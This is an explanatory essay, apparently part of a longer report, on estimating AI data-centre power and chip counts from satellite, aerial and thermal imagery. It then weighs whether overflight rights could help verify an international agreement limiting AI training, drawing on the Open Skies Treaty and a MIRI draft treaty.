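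Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre called Colossus in a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee, and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. Photographs taken from a plane on 31 March 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 35 turbines at the site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary turbines, so the other 20 were a clear violation.

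The technology site gentic.news, however, reports that Shelby County, whose health department handles air permits in Memphis, required permits only for generators that stayed in place for more than 364 days. xAI at first treated its turbines as portable and ran them without permits. If the county's rule applied, the turbines may have been legal on the day of the flight. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, says the first mobile generators arrived about four months before the data centre started up in September 2024, so even those would have been there for less than a year when the flight took place.

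The Southern Environmental Law Center gave notice of legal action under the Clean Air Act on behalf of the Memphis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. xAI removed the extra turbines and in July 2025 received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines. In January 2026, according to gentic.news, the US Environmental Protection Agency changed its standard so that large turbines need permits even for temporary use.

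Nobody seems to have disputed that there were 35 turbines, but whether that was too many depended on the permit rules and on how long each turbine had been there. A series of dated images could have helped show how long, unless xAI had replaced one turbine with another in the same spot. The Federation of American Scientists thinks a satellite could have counted the turbines just as well. But the advocacy group could choose when to fly, and it needed no foreign government's consent for an American flight over an American city.

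### From cooling equipment to facility power

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, because an operator has to install enough cooling to keep the chips from overheating. Analysts first decide what type of cooling machine they are looking at, then count the machines and their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts the number of fans, their diameter and the size of the machine into the amount of heat it can remove. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

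IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than this equipment, such as lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power when the site runs at its maximum. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

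At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts, so the estimate was off by less than 1 percent.

Most estimates are less accurate. The product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the comparison probably overstates how accurate it would be on a new site. Epoch AI estimates that, overall, 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

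The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. A side view from a low flight might have prevented the mistake. Estimating power from cooling equipment also fails at Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

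The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI calculated a facility power of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus, against an expected 300. The expected figure came from the city's utility, which said in May 2025 that it was supplying 150 megawatts and that xAI had asked for another 150. The estimate is consistent with the utility's figure, but its range is wide enough to fit many others. The utility's figure also covers only grid power, and xAI had turbines as well.

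Analysts could estimate the power supply more closely by looking at the substations. The utility had published an annotated satellite image giving the capacity of one substation as 150 megawatts. A third substation, still under construction, was about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it would supply about as much, which matched xAI's request. The Federation could infer this only because the utility had labelled the first substation.

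### From facility power to chips

To get from facility power to a number of chips, an analyst divides by the peak PUE and then by the IT power needed for each installed chip. That includes the chip's share of the server, the network and other computing equipment:

number of chips = facility power / (peak PUE × IT power per chip)

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* provides a figure for the second input. In February 2025 the site had 200,000 Nvidia chips, of which 150,000 were H100s and 50,000 were H200s, and an IT power of 278 megawatts. That works out at 1,390 watts per chip. With a peak PUE of 1.4, a facility power of 300 megawatts gives

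300,000,000 W / (1.4 × 1,390 W) ≈ 154,000 chips

| Facility power | Chips if peak PUE is 1.4 | Chips if peak PUE is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 103,000 | 120,000 |
| 300 MW | 154,000 | 180,000 |
| 500 MW | 257,000 | 300,000 |

The reported 200,000 chips fall inside the range, but the range is wide, from about 100,000 to about 300,000. The expected 300 megawatts gives fewer than 200,000 chips in both columns. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would need about 389 megawatts to run all 200,000 at full power. The turbines could have supplied the difference, or the cooling may have been more efficient than Epoch AI assumes by default.

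The figure of 1,390 watts is probably calculated rather than measured, since Epoch AI's page gives almost exactly the same ratio for when the site had half as many chips. Other sources suggest that it is about right. When the AI company Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus, it cited more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips, or roughly 1,360 watts per chip. (Epoch AI presumes Anthropic meant IT power.) Scher and Thiergart estimate about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, or 1,200 watts each.

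A larger problem is that nobody can see from above which chips are inside. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, they raised the site's IT power by 62 megawatts and its computing capacity by the equivalent of 76,000 H100s. Each B200 therefore needed about 2,070 watts but had the computing capacity of about two and a half H100s. Two sites, each with a facility power of 300 megawatts and a peak PUE of 1.4, could look identical from above even if one held 154,000 H100s and the other held about 104,000 B200s, with the computing capacity of some 263,000 H100s.

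Epoch AI usually fills this gap with estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. This method works reasonably well for a company that buys openly from Nvidia, but it would work badly for a government that had acquired its chips in secret.

The calculation also assumes that every chip has the power and cooling it needs. In September 2025, images showed that xAI had removed some of its chillers while adding new cooling towers, and that a third substation did not yet seem to be connected. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of IT power from 340 to 268 megawatts, then raised it again in November, although the chips may have stayed in their racks throughout.

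### Thermal images and idle sites

Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, which can be well above what it actually uses. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) distinguishes the two, defining utilisation as the average share of its electrical capacity that a site draws over a year. A half-empty data centre and a full one may have the same number of fans on the roof, and an ordinary photograph can't show how fast the fans are turning.

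A thermal infrared camera records heat, so it may be able to tell the two apart. López-Pellicer, Béjar and Zarazaga-Soria (2025) point out that walls and roofs block most sensors, but some can detect the heat from activity indoors. Satellites whose images are free to the public do not carry such sensors. The British company SatVu sells sharper thermal images. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, enough to distinguish buildings and large groups of cooling machines but not small fans. The 1992 treaty allowed infrared scanners on aircraft a resolution of up to 50 centimetres, seven times finer.

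The published evidence so far comes mostly from companies that sell the images. In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports SatVu's claim that the image made clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The image was about two years old or more. It came from SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, according to the space news site Payload. The European Space Agency (ESA) says HotSat-1 stopped working after a fault in December 2023.

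A bitcoin mine is a fair stand-in for an AI data centre in that both turn a great deal of electricity into heat. But an outsider can judge little about the accuracy of the image of the mine without the mine's own record of which halls were running. HotSat-2's images from May 2026 showed energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia, according to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*. SatVu said one image showed an Indian refinery working at reduced capacity. If that is right, the satellite can detect partial activity at a refinery, where the hot equipment is outdoors, but this doesn't show that it could do so for computers under a roof.

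Companies also use drones with thermal cameras. On 9 March 2026 the data company SynMax flew one at a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey (*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, 2026). The site was due to open in late 2025, and SynMax suspected that it was behind schedule. Epoch AI also sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data centre has started operating.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that its satellites can reveal a data centre starting up days or weeks before the operator announces it. This is plausible, since a large site goes from producing almost no heat to producing a lot when it starts up. Telling a site at 40 percent of capacity from one at 80 percent would be much harder, because sun and wind change the temperature of a roof, and cooling towers release much of their heat by evaporating water, so they warm the surfaces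 visible to a camera less than chillers releasing the same heat would. SatVu also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared much as it blocks visible light.

A convincing test would compare thermal images of a working AI data centre with readings from its electricity meter at several levels of load, in summer and winter. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of operating data centres as a subject for future research. Even a perfect measurement would show only how much electricity the site was using at that moment. It would not show whether the computers were training a model, running one for customers or mining bitcoin, since all three produce heat.

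### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, it is hard to tell from the images how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use.

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see chips, but says their images can still provide an independent check on construction and visible equipment, and a broad estimate of capacity. Epoch AI is more confident. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it argues that the chillers at a large site are hard to hide, and that analysts who combine images with permits and hardware specifications can estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins".

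Heim and Pilz are right about chips, as the Colossus calculation shows. They are also mostly right about power consumption, at least until someone publishes a proper test of thermal imaging. Their objection is weaker against estimates of power capacity. Epoch AI has sometimes got these almost exactly right, but its best results depend heavily on documents. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of facility power between 139 and 190 megawatts, some from images and some from direct reports, and settled on 147.

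A government with something to hide would not publish its permits, so an analyst would have to work from the images alone and accept the model's ordinary margin of error. If that margin is a factor of 1.4, an estimate of 300 megawatts means the true figure could be anywhere from about 214 to 420 megawatts. This is accurate enough to show that a site is very large, but not to check a limit on the number of chips.

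### Finding a site and watching one

The satellite images of Ajman and Colossus show sites whose locations analysts already knew. To monitor a known site, analysts need only buy a new image every few months and compare it with the last. Construction is the easiest stage to follow because clearing land, laying foundations and adding a roof change a large area, while a finished data centre changes much less. However, SynMax admits in *The Weekly Vulcan Report* that it missed early work at a site where builders had cleared the land in January 2026, because the plot was unusually small for the planned capacity.

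Someone has to decide where to look before an unknown site can be found in satellite images, so Epoch AI usually begins with news reports, company announcements and other databases. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

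In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI later raised the figure to 46 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. A well-informed group working in the open had therefore not located about half the total. That share does not measure what satellites would miss, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States.

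Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about searching for large sites. They conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. They acknowledge that this figure rests on one analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that classifies buildings in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size.

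Recognising the data centres in a sample is also easier than finding them across a country, where almost every building is something else. In a hypothetical search of a million large buildings, software that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the ordinary ones would leave analysts with about 10,000 false alarms to check. Errors on this scale help explain why the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres from images alone.

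Smaller data centres are harder to recognise because their cooling equipment looks more like that of other buildings. A 10-megawatt site may have a row of cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square metres, which is unusual. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1-megawatt data centre fits into a 12-metre container. An aircraft would get a sharper picture of the container than a satellite would, but nothing on the outside would identify it as a data centre.

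Even large data centres can be hard to identify if they are concealed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising for finding hidden data centres, because they give off heat. But many factories are also hot and use as much electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) notes that satellites can easily see the power lines to a large site, but that aluminium smelters and desalination plants have similar ones. It suggests that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that it hasn't been filled with chips.

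A government could also divide its chips among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres, which would exchange data over long-distance links while training a single model. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, less than any data centre that Clymer's software recognised.

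## Overflight rights in an agreement on AI

A search from above can miss chips that a government has spread over many small sites. Researchers who have proposed ways to verify an agreement on AI therefore combine satellites with inspections, records of chip sales and monitoring equipment inside data centres. They give aircraft little attention, and a draft treaty published in 2025 gives no state the right to fly over another.

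### What the proposals leave to outside observers

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. It counts remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence as national technical means, which need no consent from the country under suspicion. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the host's permission. The last two methods, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden use, depend on rules for manufacturers.

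Wasil and colleagues count aerial observation as remote sensing, so they place it among the methods that need no consent. That is right for satellites, but an aircraft needs the observed state's permission unless it stays outside the border. A flight over an inland data centre therefore requires consent, as an inspection does, and the observing government could lose access when cooperation breaks down.

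The same difficulty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and tracks chips. The draft defines national technical means to include satellite, aerial and thermal sensing, and Article X forbids interfering with these means or deliberately concealing things from them, much as the 1972 agreements did. Like those agreements, the draft protects only lawful observation. This excludes flights that cross a border without permission, and no other article grants that permission.

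The draft also leaves out the 1972 exception for current building practices. A government could argue that an operator that puts cooling equipment under a roof is breaking the agreement, even if it has always built that way. The operator could answer that the roof keeps out the weather and that the concealment is not deliberate.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect methods that need no cooperation to show broadly what a state is doing, such as its investment in computing and power, but not to show reliably what the computers are calculating. They judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would install verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, trusted by both sides,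 to check the results without exposing secrets.

In MIRI's other paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could register new chips from the factory onwards, check a random sample at each declared data centre and leave cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart thought a search for secret data centres might work if an agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips. They expected smaller sites to be too easy to hide for an agreement to rely on such a search.

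Chip records would have a gap too if they began with new chips. According to MIRI's draft agreement, smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so governments would still have a reason to look for large sites from above.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre propose a new international inspectorate that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports, the use of cloud computing and data volunteered by operators. Its inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when something looked wrong. The proposal does not include aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one element of future agreements and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team of image analysts.

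### The size of site that matters

MIRI's draft agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The time needed to reach the ban is

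time = 10²⁴ / (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

MIRI assumes that an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, half its maximum at low numerical precision. With 10,000 chips, the calculation gives about 101,000 seconds, or 28 hours. The table also shows facility power, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 1,200 watts per chip, and MIRI's rating of satellites and aircraft for international verification.

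| H100s or equivalent | Approximate facility power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellites and aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 3 hours | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 28 hours | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 12 days | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 0.12 MW | 117 days | Not rated useful |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | Not rated useful |

The smallest data centres that Clymer's software recognised in satellite images drew about 10 megawatts, roughly 500 times as much as 16 H100s. A better camera cannot detect 16 H100s, because they fit into two servers that can sit in an ordinary office. MIRI expects sales records and whistleblowers to remain very useful for a cluster of 16 chips. It rates inspections very useful down to 100 chips and somewhat useful at 16.

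A limit on AI training that can be verified from the air now may soon become harder to verify that way. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of about three each year, and that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of a given capability in a given time would fall by a factor of 4.8 a year. A training run that needed 100 megawatts today would need about 4 megawatts in two years. MIRI's draft would restrict research into better algorithms and more efficient chips to stop this, but that research is much harder to observe from the air than a building.

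### Three ways to look at the same data centres

Negotiators could copy any of three earlier arrangements. A right modelled on the Antarctic Treaty would let a party fly over any part of another's territory at any time. One modelled on the 1992 Open Skies Treaty would limit flights to a yearly quota and require notice of each flight and sharing of the images. The third arrangement, protection of national technical means, would leave observation to satellites and forbid states to interfere with them or hide things from them.

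| Question | Antarctic-type right | 1992-type right | Protected national technical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a large undeclared site been built? | A close look at a suspect site with little warning | A close look after four days' warning | Repeated searches of a whole country |
| Has a declared site outgrown its power limit? | Can identify new outdoor equipment | The same, if the treaty allows sharper cameras | Can count large new outdoor equipment |
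| Is a declared site running a forbidden training job? | No | No | No |

#### A large undeclared site

Satellites are much better for the first search because they can cover a whole country repeatedly. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent, sharp image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. If software picked out 10,000 suspicious buildings, taking a closer look at each one would cost about 10 million dollars at 1,000 dollars per image.

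Observing all 10,000 buildings from aircraft would take far longer. If the host had to accept 42 flights a year, as the United States did under the 1992 treaty, one observing state could make at most 21 of them. At 20 buildings per flight, it would need about 24 years. A right like the one in the Antarctic Treaty would remove the quota, but the state would still have to find the aircraft and crews.

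Aircraft make more sense once analysts have a short list of possible sites. Sharper photographs and heat images from aircraft could help distinguish a data centre from a factory, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the building contained AI chips.

With four days' warning, an operator could do little to hide a building but would have ample time to turn the chips off, so a thermal camera would show a cool roof. An unannounced flight is harder to prepare for than a notified flight or a satellite pass. However, flights under an Antarctic-type right would lose some of their surprise over an inhabited country, because air traffic controllers would have to make room for the aircraft and the host's radar would follow it.

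As in 1992, shared images would matter most to governments without good satellites of their own, not to Washington or Beijing.

Flights could also help between the first suspicion and an inspection. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a host must open a suspect site within 24 hours after the coalition's council calls for an inspection. During that time, other parties may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. An aircraft or drone could stay overhead and follow a lorry, which a passing satellite could not do. The 1992 treaty would be a poor model for this because it forbids aircraft from circling a site.

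A more serious weakness in the draft's inspection procedure is that the council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing data trigger an inspection automatically, because states often fail to request one when the suspect has a powerful protector. A standing right of overflight would be a less intrusive way around the same problem, since the observing state could fly without a vote and the host would not have to let anyone into the building. But the host could still refuse the aircraft, as Russia and Turkey did under the 1992 treaty.

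#### A declared site and its power limit

MIRI's draft limits chips and training instead of electricity. Governments might choose a power limit because much of the equipment that supplies and cools a large site stands outdoors. Suppose the limit for one site is 300 megawatts, and estimates from images are accurate to within a factor of 1.4. An estimate would have to reach 420 megawatts before the low end of its range reached 300. An operator could therefore exceed the limit by a fair margin without giving observers a strong case.

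Comparing images over time avoids much of this error. Inspectors could visit once and record that 30 identical chillers cool the site. If a later image showed 36 of the same kind, cooling capacity would have grown by 20 percent, even if the exact capacity of each chiller was uncertain. The operator might say that the extra six were spares, and inspectors would then have a specific claim to check.

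Aircraft could help identify the new machines, but the 1992 treaty's camera limit is too coarse to show the fans on many chillers. A clause for AI data centres would need a finer limit, which the parties could apply only to declared sites so that crews did not photograph everything else in the same detail.

When the equipment is indoors, a sealed electricity meter would provide far better evidence than an aerial camera. MIRI's draft agreement already allows monitors to measure power inside declared facilities. Overhead images would then be useful for finding power supplies that bypass the meter, such as gas turbines like those xAI used at Colossus.

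Even if electricity use could be measured perfectly, a fixed limit on it would not hold computing capacity steady, because newer chips do more computing with the same power. An agreement that limited electricity as a proxy for computing would have to lower its limits as chips improved, or send inspectors to see which chips were installed.

#### A forbidden training job

Observers using aircraft or satellites cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work, because both kinds of work produce heat under the same roof. Under a 1992-type right, a site with 10,000 H100s could also begin a run when notice of a flight arrived, pass MIRI's limit 28 hours later and still have almost three days before the aircraft took off. An unannounced flight might arrive during the run, but the crew would see only a data centre in use.

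Scher and Thiergart describe ways to check for banned training from inside a data centre. In one, the operator would keep a log of the work each chip had done, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted. If the results matched and the log accounted for enough of the chips' time, too little time would remain for a banned training run. Another method would limit the connections between chips, so that a group of 128 could exchange data quickly among themselves but send very little outside the group. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they couldn't train efficiently with other groups. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify training if a government was trying to disguise it.

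Outside observation is more useful when the rule is that a site must be off. MIRI's draft requires operators to power down chips whose use the coalition cannot verify, and it relies on inspectors or other approved methods to check that they stay off. If a large site that was supposed to be off gave off a lot of heat, that would need an explanation, whatever its computers were doing. Thermal satellites could make frequent checks, and unannounced flights would make it riskier to run the chips between satellite passes. Thermal imaging is unproven on AI data centres, but telling whether a site is on should be much easier than measuring a partial load.

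### Secrets, targets and owners

Companies would object that flights expose commercial secrets. Images can show rivals how fast a company is building and how it cools its data halls, but much of this information is already for sale. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies analysis of data centres based partly on satellite images. The most valuable secrets, such as the models and the code that trains them, can't be seen from the air, so flights threaten them less than inspectors do.

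Sharing the pictures would strengthen the commercial objection. If every party could obtain them, as under the 1992 treaty, a government could pass them to a domestic company. Under an AI agreement, close-up images could instead go to an international inspectorate, which would give the parties only its findings. Smaller states would then lose the independent view that made the 1992 arrangement attractive to them.

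Khrushchev's objection about targeting applies to AI data centres, because MIRI's draft agreement would let states take "protective actions", including military force, to destroy AI hardware as a last resort. The draft favours gathering chips in fewer places partly because other states could disable them more easily there. It also cites as a precedent the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, which followed years of aerial inspection. A government that accepted flights under this agreement would have good reason to think the photographs might guide a strike.

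Overflights would do little to help an attacker find the big data centres, because their locations are already well known. Secrecy gave Soviet bombers some protection, but it gives almost none to a site that draws 300 megawatts. Close-up images could still show an attacker which transformers or cooling units the halls depended on. Supporters of the draft might welcome this, since they want governments to fear that a secret project would not survive. The government being photographed would probably object, and it could refuse the flights without interfering with satellites.

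A crew searching for undeclared data centres could also photograph air defences and military bases along the way. Soviet negotiators complained of a similar risk in 1990. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, which would allow narrow flight corridors to declared data centres. These corridors would make flights more acceptable to governments, but observers confined to them could not look for undeclared data centres.

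Private ownership is less of an obstacle to flights than to inspections. A state controls its airspace, so it can admit a foreign aircraft without asking the company that owns the site below. It needs domestic law to send foreign inspectors into a private building. MIRI cites as a precedent the American legislation that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also suggests that the US government could compensate owners if it had to take their property to bring chips together.

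The companies' foreign sites are a harder problem. If an American company runs chips in the United Arab Emirates, the United States cannot consent to flights there, just as it could not open the Philippines to Soviet aircraft in 1990. The Emirates would have to join the agreement. Until then, China could watch the site by satellite but would have no right to fly over it.

### Dispersed and hidden computing

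Overflight cannot solve the problem of dispersal, in which a government splits a training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart argue that even if using 20 sites raised the cost of a run by 30 percent, a government determined to break the agreement could afford it. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and a government could put AI chips in some of them without changing much outside. Even clear aerial photographs of all 20 sites might therefore show only what appear to be ordinary data centres.

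Supporters of outside observation can reply that dispersing a project across small sites makes it slower and more complicated, and involves more people who might talk. A government that wanted to avoid these problems would have to build a large site and risk being seen. Aircraft add little to that risk, however, because satellites can already observe very large sites. Chip records and whistleblowers are a better defence than aircraft against small sites.

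A government could also hide a large site underground or disguise it as another energy-intensive plant. Doing so takes time and money, and the construction may be visible even if the finished site is not. MIRI's draft agreement makes this argument about buried power lines, which would take a long time to lay and would leave signs visible in satellite images. Regular images from before and during construction are therefore more useful than a flight afterwards.

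A ban on concealment would let observers complain without first proving what was inside a building. They could ask why a supposed warehouse needed hidden cooling, and the host would have five days to clarify under MIRI's dispute procedure. But many legitimate sites are secret, including military data centres, and MIRI would allow more automated monitoring and less foreign access there. A government could use that exception to delay an answer, so the parties would need to agree in advance which sites it covered.

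### What governments have agreed by October 2026

The United States and China have begun talks, but there appears to be no agreement between governments that limits AI training and lets other states verify the limit. MIRI cites a 2024 understanding between the two countries that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons, but neither aircraft nor satellites could verify such a promise.

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange is due by November. The channel and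 the dialogue do not in themselves limit chips or open data centres to inspection.

The talks could produce an arrangement that satellites can check without any right of overflight. MIRI's draft agreement sketches a path with an early stage in which the two governments would tell each other in confidence, once a year, where their most consequential AI systems run and how large those data centres are. Each could compare the list with its own satellite images and ask about any large sites missing from it. This would resemble the exchange of blueprints that Eisenhower proposed in 1955, except that each side would check with satellites instead of the aircraft that Moscow refused.
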